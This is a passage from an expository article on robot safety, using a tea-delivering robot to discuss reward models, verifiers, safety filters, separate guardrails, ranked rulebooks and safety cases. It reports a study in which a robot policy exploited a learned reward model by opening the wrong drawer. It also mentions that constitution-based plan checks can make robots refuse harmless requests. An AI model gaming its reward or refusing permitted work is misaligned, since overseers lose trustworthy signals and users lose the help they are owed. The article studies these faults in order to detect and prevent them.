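Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one path that departed from their original rules, and they chose the alternative in 44% of all comparisons. The revised rules cut trip times by about 14%. Wilde and colleagues take this as a sign that people hadn't realised how much their rules would lengthen trips. Some participants were frustrated at having to choose between two bad paths. Others rejected a path because it broke an important rule, although they wouldn't have minded the minor violation on the same path, and the software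 couldn't distinguish between the two violations.

The participants set the rules for the factory without input from the people who walk around in it. If a participant draws an area to avoid around a busy walkway and then accepts a path through it, the factory saves time and the pedestrians bear the risk. A robot trained on such comparisons learns how the person making them weighs time against risk. Likewise, when an owner chooses between two videos of a robot bringing her tea, her choice reflects her own trade-off, even if others bear the risk.

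For larger systems, engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores new attempts without asking anyone. The usual assumption is that people prefer attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made.

Suppose ten people compare the quick route over the lap with the slower one behind the sofa. Nine choose the quick route and one objects strongly. The best fit puts the quick route ahead by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. A robot that maximises this score takes the quick route on every delivery, so the objection doesn't change its behaviour. The scores also don't show that nine people gained a few seconds while the tenth feared a scald. Counting strength of feeling would help, but a large enough majority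 could still outvote the person under the mug. Engineers could instead collect bystanders' comparisons separately, but they would still have to decide when a single objection is enough to rule out a route.

Raters can also compare only what the video shows. In a silent clip, a delivery that interrupts the owner's call looks the same as one that doesn't, so the raters' choices provide no basis for scoring one above the other, however differently the people in the room felt about them.

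### When the policy exploits the reward model

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less we can infer about the task from a high score. Reward models are still useful. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), scores from a vision-language model improved a robot's performance on all four real-world tasks tested. But training can also lead a policy to behaviour that the model overrates.

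Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied this with Robometer, a reward model developed using comparisons between trajectories. They used Robometer's scores to train a simulated arm's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but openings of the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When they instead trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose at least as much and wrong openings hardly changed. On a real arm, with 120 trials for each condition, the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

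The usual checks would have missed this. The success rate had gone up, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But in most failures, the robot achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result. If training maximises the reward $r$ but penalises departures from the original policy $\pi_0$, the ideal new policy is

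$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. While the penalty is strong, any kind of outcome with an above-average score becomes more common. A simplified calculation, which gives every attempt of a kind the same score and sets $\beta$ to 0.5, comes close to what happened:

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
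|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

A robot can learn to open the wrong drawer even if that scores no higher than opening the right one, because it only has to score higher than the weak attempts that make up most of the robot's early behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to the tea, though Luo and colleagues didn't test anything like it. Early in training, most of the robot's attempts will probably never reach the owner. A delivery that passes over the visitor's lap does reach the owner, so a model that scores progress will score it well above average. Training then makes such deliveries more common, along with the good ones. Robometer bases its score on eight frames. If these are evenly spaced over a 40-second delivery, they are nearly six seconds apart, and the mug could pass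 over the visitor between two of them.

To fix this, Luo and colleagues copied the simulation's final state, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, and scored pictures of the altered copy. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, so training no longer encouraged it. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%. This fix wouldn't protect the visitor, because the mug can pass over their lap without moving anything the software could put back.

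Their check before training applies more widely. Engineers run the original policy, sort its attempts by outcome and see whether any unwanted type of attempt scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and in seven the prediction was made before training began. For the tea robot, engineers could sort early deliveries by whether the mug passed over anyone.

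## Testing and enforcing the three requirements, and resolving conflicts

Sorting a robot's early attempts by what went wrong helps engineers choose a reward. Before the finished robot goes into a home, someone also has to decide whether it is good enough, using separate evidence for each requirement.

### Evidence for each requirement

Showing correctness takes a proof, if the network is small enough for one, or a large number of logged trials. The trials' coverage matters as well as their number. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, ask whether the tests cover every safety requirement, enough combinations of surroundings, and unlikely events that could do serious harm. They warn against describing the surroundings too coarsely. If a test plan lists only "walls", testers may overlook glass ones,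 which some laser sensors can't detect. If it lists only "people", they may overlook the difference between adults and children, even though two hundred deliveries past seated adults without incident are weak evidence that the robot is safe around a toddler.

To test intent, engineers can use contrasting instructions. Suppose a robot's owner and her guest sit in two different seats, and the owner says either "bring me the tea" or "take the tea to my guest". The engineers try both requests, then have the two people swap seats and try both again. A policy that ignores the words goes to the same seat for both requests, so it gets two of the four deliveries right. A policy that has learned to associate "me" with one particular seat also gets two right. A policy can get all four right only by using both the words and the scene, or by luck, which repeating the test would expose.

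These tests cover where the robot delivers but not how, so somebody also has to ask the owner what she wants. It's better to record her answer before the robot moves, because luck and hindsight can affect a later judgment.

Studies of acceptability should put people in the roles they would have in real life. Someone who has just asked for tea is a poor substitute for a guest who hasn't heard the request. Small studies can also miss people with strong objections. If 2% of guests would object to a route, a study of 30 guests has about a 55% chance of including none of them ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Researchers therefore need to recruit people who are likely to be affected differently, such as wheelchair users who can't easily move out of the way.

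A survey measures only whether people accept a behaviour, so reviewers have to judge the reasons behind their answers. They also need records from many visits to detect whether the robot discriminates between guests.

### What automatic verifiers can judge

People can't watch every attempt, so engineers automate much of the judging. Wan and colleagues, whose survey is called *No Free Checker*, use "verifier" for anything that takes a situation and a robot's behaviour and returns a score. They group verifiers by the source of the judgement:

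| Source of judgement | Example | What a high score means | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A rater compares two videos | The rater preferred this behaviour | Slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent |
| A written rule | Software checks that tilt stays below 15 degrees | The recorded behaviour satisfies the rule | The rule or the measurements omit something important |
| A trained model | A vision-language model scores a video | The model classes the behaviour as good | The model is unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of video |
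| The robot's own model | Software reads the policy's confidence in its next movement | The movement is familiar to the policy | Familiar mistakes score well |

Written rules are the natural choice for testing correctness. They take little computation once the measurements exist, but measurements are harder to get outside simulation. A simulator provides the mug's exact position, whereas a real robot has to estimate it from its cameras. A language model can write the rules, which saves work but may introduce mistakes. Wan and colleagues describe two systems, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, in which a model turns a task into constraints on the robot's movement. Code-as-Monitor tests whether the generated code runs. In requirements engineering terms, both systems automate verification but omit validation, because neither checks whether the constraints match what the task requires.

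Trained models can judge things that are hard to write as rules, including whether a video seems to match a request, but they still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. In one study in the survey, some of the most capable models classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Accuracy also depends on the kind of video, so a figure measured on one kind shouldn't be applied to another. Another verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a model that predicts what the robot's cameras would see than on recordings of the same tasks.

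Signals from the robot's own policy are the easiest to obtain, and they can give early warning that the robot is having trouble. They are of little use for judging whether its behaviour is acceptable. If in every demonstration the tea was carried over the sofa, the policy may be most confident when the robot carries a hot mug over the lap of someone sitting there.

How much error engineers can tolerate depends on what they use the score for. If they use it to choose among existing recordings, occasional mistakes tend to average out. If they use it as a reward, the robot may learn to exploit a single weakness in it, as happened when Robometer's scores led a robot to open the wrong drawer more often. Wan and colleagues found little research on this in robotics.

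The survey proposes a way to detect it. Engineers score the policy before and after training, both with the verifier used in training and with a panel of verifiers that training never used, and calculate

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the improvement according to the training verifier and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the improvement according to the panel. If the first score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the panel's rises from 0.50 to 0.56, the ratio is 0.2, so the panel confirms only a fifth of the apparent gain. A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the panel can detect the relevant fault. Five verifiers that all judge the final position of the mug will agree about a delivery over the visitor's lap.

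Training can also invalidate a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, works only if new cases resemble those used for calibration. Training a policy against a verifier changes which cases the verifier receives, so engineers have to recalibrate the verifier afterwards.

### Changing the policy by further training

A verifier can be used to improve a policy as well as to judge it. One approach is constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the safety limit separate from the reward:

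$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $C$ measures the violations during an attempt, and $d$ is the highest average $C$ the designers allow. A common method adds a penalty for violations and adjusts it automatically, raising it while the average $C$ is above $d$ and lowering it when the average is below. Designers then choose a tolerable collision rate, such as one in 10,000 trips, instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a collision.

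*SafeVLA* (2025) trains VLA models this way. Fan and colleagues describe its safety signal as a total cost of violations, defined only for the simulated environment built for the method. The approach mainly serves correctness, because the cost includes only violations that somebody has specified. It can also permit unfair treatment, because $d$ limits an average. The robot could meet a limit of one collision in 10,000 trips even if nearly all its collisions were with the one guest who uses a walking frame.

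Another approach is to train a policy on pairs of attempts. Fan and colleagues, who created SafeVLA-Bench, had the π0.5 model make 1,600 attempts at simulated tabletop tasks and scored them against the benchmark's safety limits. They then formed 607 pairs in which both attempts started from the same situation and completed the task, but only one stayed within the limits. They used direct preference optimisation to train the policy to favour the safe attempt in each pair, without fitting a separate reward model. Task success alone couldn't have provided this signal, because both attempts had succeeded.

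They tested the result on 200 episodes with new starting situations:

| | Before | After (average of three training runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with no violation | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Tasks completed | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Tasks completed with a violation | 14.5% | 8.2% |

Safety improved in all three runs, reaching 94.5% in the best one. The small loss of task success seems a good trade. However, about one episode in eleven still contained a violation, and the tests covered only one group of tasks.

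The scenes contained no people, so the figures don't measure acceptability, and the new behaviour could be less acceptable than the old. Suppose a mug is more likely to tilt when the robot turns, and the straight route passes over the visitor's lap. Pairs labelled only for tilt would then favour the straight route, so training on them would make the robot more correct but send it over the visitor more often. Engineers could prevent this by adding pairs in which both deliveries are level and only one passes over somebody.

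### Safety filters

Further training makes bad movements less likely but doesn't block them. A safety filter checks each movement just before the robot carries it out, and changes or blocks any that would break a constraint.

A common kind uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from the edge of a permitted region. Suppose the mug must stay at least 1 m from a seated visitor, and $x$ is its current distance in metres. The barrier function is $h = x - 1$, and the filter limits the speed $v$ at which the mug may approach:

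$$v \le k\,h.$$

With $k = 0.5$ per second, the limit is 0.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.1 m/s at 1.2 m, and zero at 1 m. If the policy outputs 0.4 m/s, the filter does nothing until the mug is 1.8 m away, then slows it more as it gets closer. The mug never comes closer than 1 m, provided the visitor stays still, the distance measurement is right and the robot can slow down as commanded.

Real filters have to account for braking and for people who move. One method in the survey by Wan and colleagues calculates everywhere a person could get to within the planning period. Another, tested in simulation with recorded human movement, lets a robot arm continue only if it could stop completely before the person could come within its range. Using this check during training also improved the policy, because collisions no longer ended practice attempts early.

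In one design, the theorem covers an exact mathematical function, but the robot uses a neural network that approximates it. The theorem's guarantee applies to the network only if engineers verify the network separately, and the original experiments did not include this step.

Newer filters choose constraints to suit the scene. Tsai and colleagues describe one that restricts a robot arm differently depending on whether it holds a cup of water or a dry sponge. Another, called CORE, uses camera images to infer where a robot shouldn't go and then keeps it out. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, so the robot was meeting a specification that was itself wrong. The robot respected the boundaries that CORE had drawn correctly.

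A filter that protects the visitor can keep the robot from doing what the owner asked. If her table is 80 cm from the visitor, the robot will slow down, stay just over 1 m away from the visitor and never deliver the tea. If the filter enforces a safe distance by stopping the arm abruptly, the tea can also spill.

The conflict is more direct when the filter overrides a person who is controlling the machine. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), people drove in a realistic racing simulator. Some had a conventional filter, which intervenes abruptly at the last moment, and others had one designed to change their steering and braking smoothly and as little as possible. Drivers with the smoother filter reported more control, comfort and satisfaction than those with the conventional one, and it still kept them safe. Compared with no assistance, it improved safety without reducing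 their sense of control. So a filter doesn't have to frustrate its user, though racing drivers who expect assistance may react differently from someone whose robot refuses to bring a drink to the table.

Letting the user override the filter is also risky. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't understand what a machine is doing may take over when it is behaving safely and make matters worse. If the robot swings wide round the sofa, the owner may think it is lost, grab its arm and spill the tea on her guest. At Warsaw, by contrast, the aircraft's logic was wrong for the situation and the pilots could not override it. Designers therefore have to decide who can override each limit.

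### Checks on plans

A plan check runs earlier, before the robot starts moving. The simplest kind serves correctness by testing whether each action is possible. For instance, it rejects a plan to pour tea from an empty pot or to pick up a mug with a full gripper. Wan and colleagues note that such checks depend on a description of actions and their conditions that people have to maintain by hand. A plan check can instead serve intent by comparing the plan with the request and asking the user about any doubt, or acceptability by comparing the plan with a robot constitution.

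These checks have different side effects. A constitution may cause the robot to refuse harmless requests, and asking the owner a question may interrupt their call. The check also has no information about the route if the plan contains only "take the mug to the table".

The timing of a rejection also matters. In Kim and colleagues' hot-pan example, a fixed rule against hot objects near children might reject the plan when the child approaches and freeze the robot with the pan still in its gripper. They propose having the plan check work with the safety filter. The check raises the required clearance, and the filter determines whether the robot can maintain it. The robot then slows down and moves the pan farther from the child, and stops or asks for help only if it can't maintain the clearance.

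### The argument for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues go further and argue that mechanisms like these, separate from the main model, are necessary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots in homes will meet dangerous situations that are rare or missing in their training data, and people's expectations will change.
2. These dangers are of different kinds. A distance filter can't tell that handing over a knife is a bad idea, and a model that can reason about knives may be too slow to prevent a collision.
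3. If safety exists only inside the main model, nothing can stop an unsafe movement when that model is wrong.
4. An added safeguard that covers only one kind of danger leaves the others unguarded.
5. So a robot needs several guardrails outside the main model, which the model can't bypass.

In one design, a "decision gate" checks the robot's plans and an "action gate" filters its movements. Engineers can test or replace either gate without retraining the robot.

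The first two premises are well supported. The third is true almost by definition, but the guardrail can be wrong too. Even if the model can't bypass the guardrail, it will still allow a delivery over the visitor's lap if none of its rules forbid that. The argument therefore makes a good case for a second check, but it doesn't show that the check will be adequate.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the policy proposes an unacceptable route in 2% of deliveries and the gate misses 5% of unacceptable routes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the robot takes an unacceptable route in 0.1% of deliveries. But if both tend to miss the same problems, the gate might miss half of the unacceptable routes the policy actually proposes, which raises the rate to 1%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since models from different companies often share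 training data and design choices. Tsai and colleagues add that a planner, monitor and controller may each work as designed while relying on the same outdated information about the room.

Using several guardrails together can also make a robot too cautious. If the plan check adds half a metre to the required clearance and the filter adds another half metre, the robot may find no route through an ordinary living room. The two need to share a margin, which makes them somewhat less independent.

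Guardrails that judge one action at a time can also miss problems that build up. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that each step of an interaction may be acceptable while the whole is not. It is reasonable to ask a visitor once to move their feet, for example, but not eight times in an evening. In their system, a second model checks each proposed response against rules for the whole interaction. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the system has to estimate how the interaction is going and social norms are hard to turn into precise rules.

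### The case for building safety into the model

Kim and colleagues give a fair account of the opposing view, that training should build safe behaviour into a robot. Its supporters point to training on human feedback, which has made language models noticeably better at doing what users want, and to proposals to make safety a goal from the start of training.

Robot experiments offer some further support. In HazardArena, training π0 to refuse worked better than using a separate judge, though the training examples resembled the test. The sudden knocks recorded in SafeVLA-Bench also leave a monitor almost no time to react, so the only reliable remedy may be a policy that doesn't knock into things.

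A policy that rarely proposes bad movements also needs fewer interventions, which can themselves cause problems. If the robot normally carries a full mug behind the sofa, a filter doesn't have to stop it beside the visitor's knees, where the drink could spill on them.

But training doesn't enforce a firm limit. Ramnauth and colleagues describe its guarantees as statistical, because the training examples cover only a small part of what can happen. Training can be combined with an outside filter. Training is better suited to the many small choices that make a delivery quiet, smooth and considerate, and a filter to the few limits that engineers can state and measure. Kim and colleagues themselves see guardrails as a complement to training.

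### Ranking the rules

Training and guardrails both need a way to settle conflicts between rules. For self-driving cars, Censi and colleagues (2019) developed the rulebook, a set of ranked rules, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero meaning no violation. Some rules rank above others, and some pairs may have no ranking.

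If $r(x)$ is the amount by which trajectory $x$ violates rule $r$, then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ when, for every rule $r$ with $r(x) > r(y)$, there is a higher-ranked rule $r'$ with $r'(x) < r'(y)$. In words, a trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose the tea robot has three rules. The rule that protects people from hot drinks ranks above the other two, which are not ranked against each other.

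| Rule | Over the lap | Behind the sofa, carefully | Behind the sofa, quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds with an open hot drink above a person (highest priority) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Seconds later than the owner wanted | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Degrees of tilt above the limit | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Of the first two trajectories, the careful route is worse on lateness and tilt but better on the rule that ranks above both. It is therefore preferred, and would be even if it were ten minutes late.

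Unlike the rulebook, a weighted sum lets a large enough time saving outweigh carrying the mug over the visitor. If each second above a person adds 10 penalty points, and each second of delay and each degree of tilt adds 1, the lap route scores 15 and the careful route scores 8, so the robot still takes the careful route. But if a longer detour made the careful route 20 seconds late, its penalty would rise to 22, and the robot would carry the mug over the visitor's lap.

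The ranking doesn't determine whether the careful or the quick route behind the sofa is better. They tie on the highest rule, but the quick route is better on lateness and the careful route is better on tilt, so neither is at least as good as the other on every rule. Someone could rank punctuality above tilt, or the reverse, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer either order.

Strict priority can also produce absurd results. If the robot is bringing urgent medication along with the tea, the rulebook requires it to accept an hour's delay rather than carry the mug over somebody's slipper for a tenth of a second. The designers could exempt brief crossings or add a higher-ranked rule about medical need, but only if they anticipate the case.

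Uncertainty is also a problem, because the rulebook compares complete trajectories but the robot has to choose before the outcome is known. If the designers apply strict priority to probabilities, even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the highest rule outweighs any certain benefit to the owner, and the robot will probably stay in the kitchen. If they ignore chances below some threshold, they have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which again means trading safety against usefulness.

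Rulebooks are more helpful for dividing authority. Censi and colleagues work out which changes add detail to a rulebook without reversing its existing preferences, such as ranking two previously unranked rules or adding a new rule below the existing ones. A regulator or manufacturer could therefore fix bystander protection at the top and let the owner rank punctuality and tilt. Her ranking would decide which of the two routes behind the sofa the robot takes, but it couldn't make the robot carry the mug over her guest.

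### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Companies that make dangerous machines often have to explain why their safety evidence is good enough. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. The SACE guidance from the University of York shows how to build one for an autonomous system. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly to revise the part on verification.

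The argument starts from the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its working life. Engineers describe where and how it will operate, identify situations in which its decisions could cause harm, and write requirements that would make each situation sufficiently unlikely or harmless. They then divide the requirements among the parts of the system and gather evidence that each part meets its share.

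For the tea robot, one dangerous situation would be a guest sitting between the kitchen and the owner when the robot takes the shortest route. A safety requirement might be that the robot never carries an open hot drink over a person. The cameras must then find people, the temperature sensor must identify hot drinks, and the route planner must keep the two apart. If the temperature sensor fails, the robot could treat every drink as hot. SACE describes a similar response, in which a passenger shuttle slows down after losing its long-range sensors.

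Correctness fits into this argument most easily, since the verification stage checks whether the system satisfies its safety requirements. The guidance treats the quality of those requirements separately. Before anyone tests the robot against them, people with different expertise should confirm that the requirements are clear and cover every identified danger. Engineers who use formal proofs also have to show that the formula expresses what the requirement was meant to achieve.

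The process gives less weight to the owner's intent. It starts from what users need in general, but a misunderstood request enters the safety argument only if it could cause harm. In one of the guidance's examples, distraction could cause harm, so an automatic insulin pump in a busy intensive care unit must not distract nurses unnecessarily with its alarms. A needless announcement during the owner's phone call wouldn't cause harm, so the tea robot could have an excellent safety case and still annoy her every day. Its maker would need a separate argument about intent, supported by tests with contrasting instructions and by what users say they meant.

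SACE leaves most questions of acceptability to be settled elsewhere, because it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. Hawkins and colleagues say that this definition has to account for law, ethics and people's tolerance of risk. To show how hard that is, they cite a UK Law Commission consultation on whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None of these options won a majority.

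They also mention judging a car in specific situations instead of by its average performance, which should help distribute risk more fairly. The makers of a tea robot could do the same by reporting results separately for children, people who can't move away quickly, and guests who don't know the robot.

Learned behaviour makes every step of such an argument less certain. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine where this uncertainty comes from and what would bring AI-based autonomous systems closer to the standard expected of conventional ones. They propose combining several extensions to existing methods, which they say may partly close the gaps.

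The people who accept a risk are often not the ones exposed to it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, automotive engineers judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, but its passengers and other road users could be hurt. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to record and communicate their reasons for accepting a risk. A robot's owner may read those reasons in the manual, but her visitor probably won't, so someone has to warn the visitor about risks such as hot tea.
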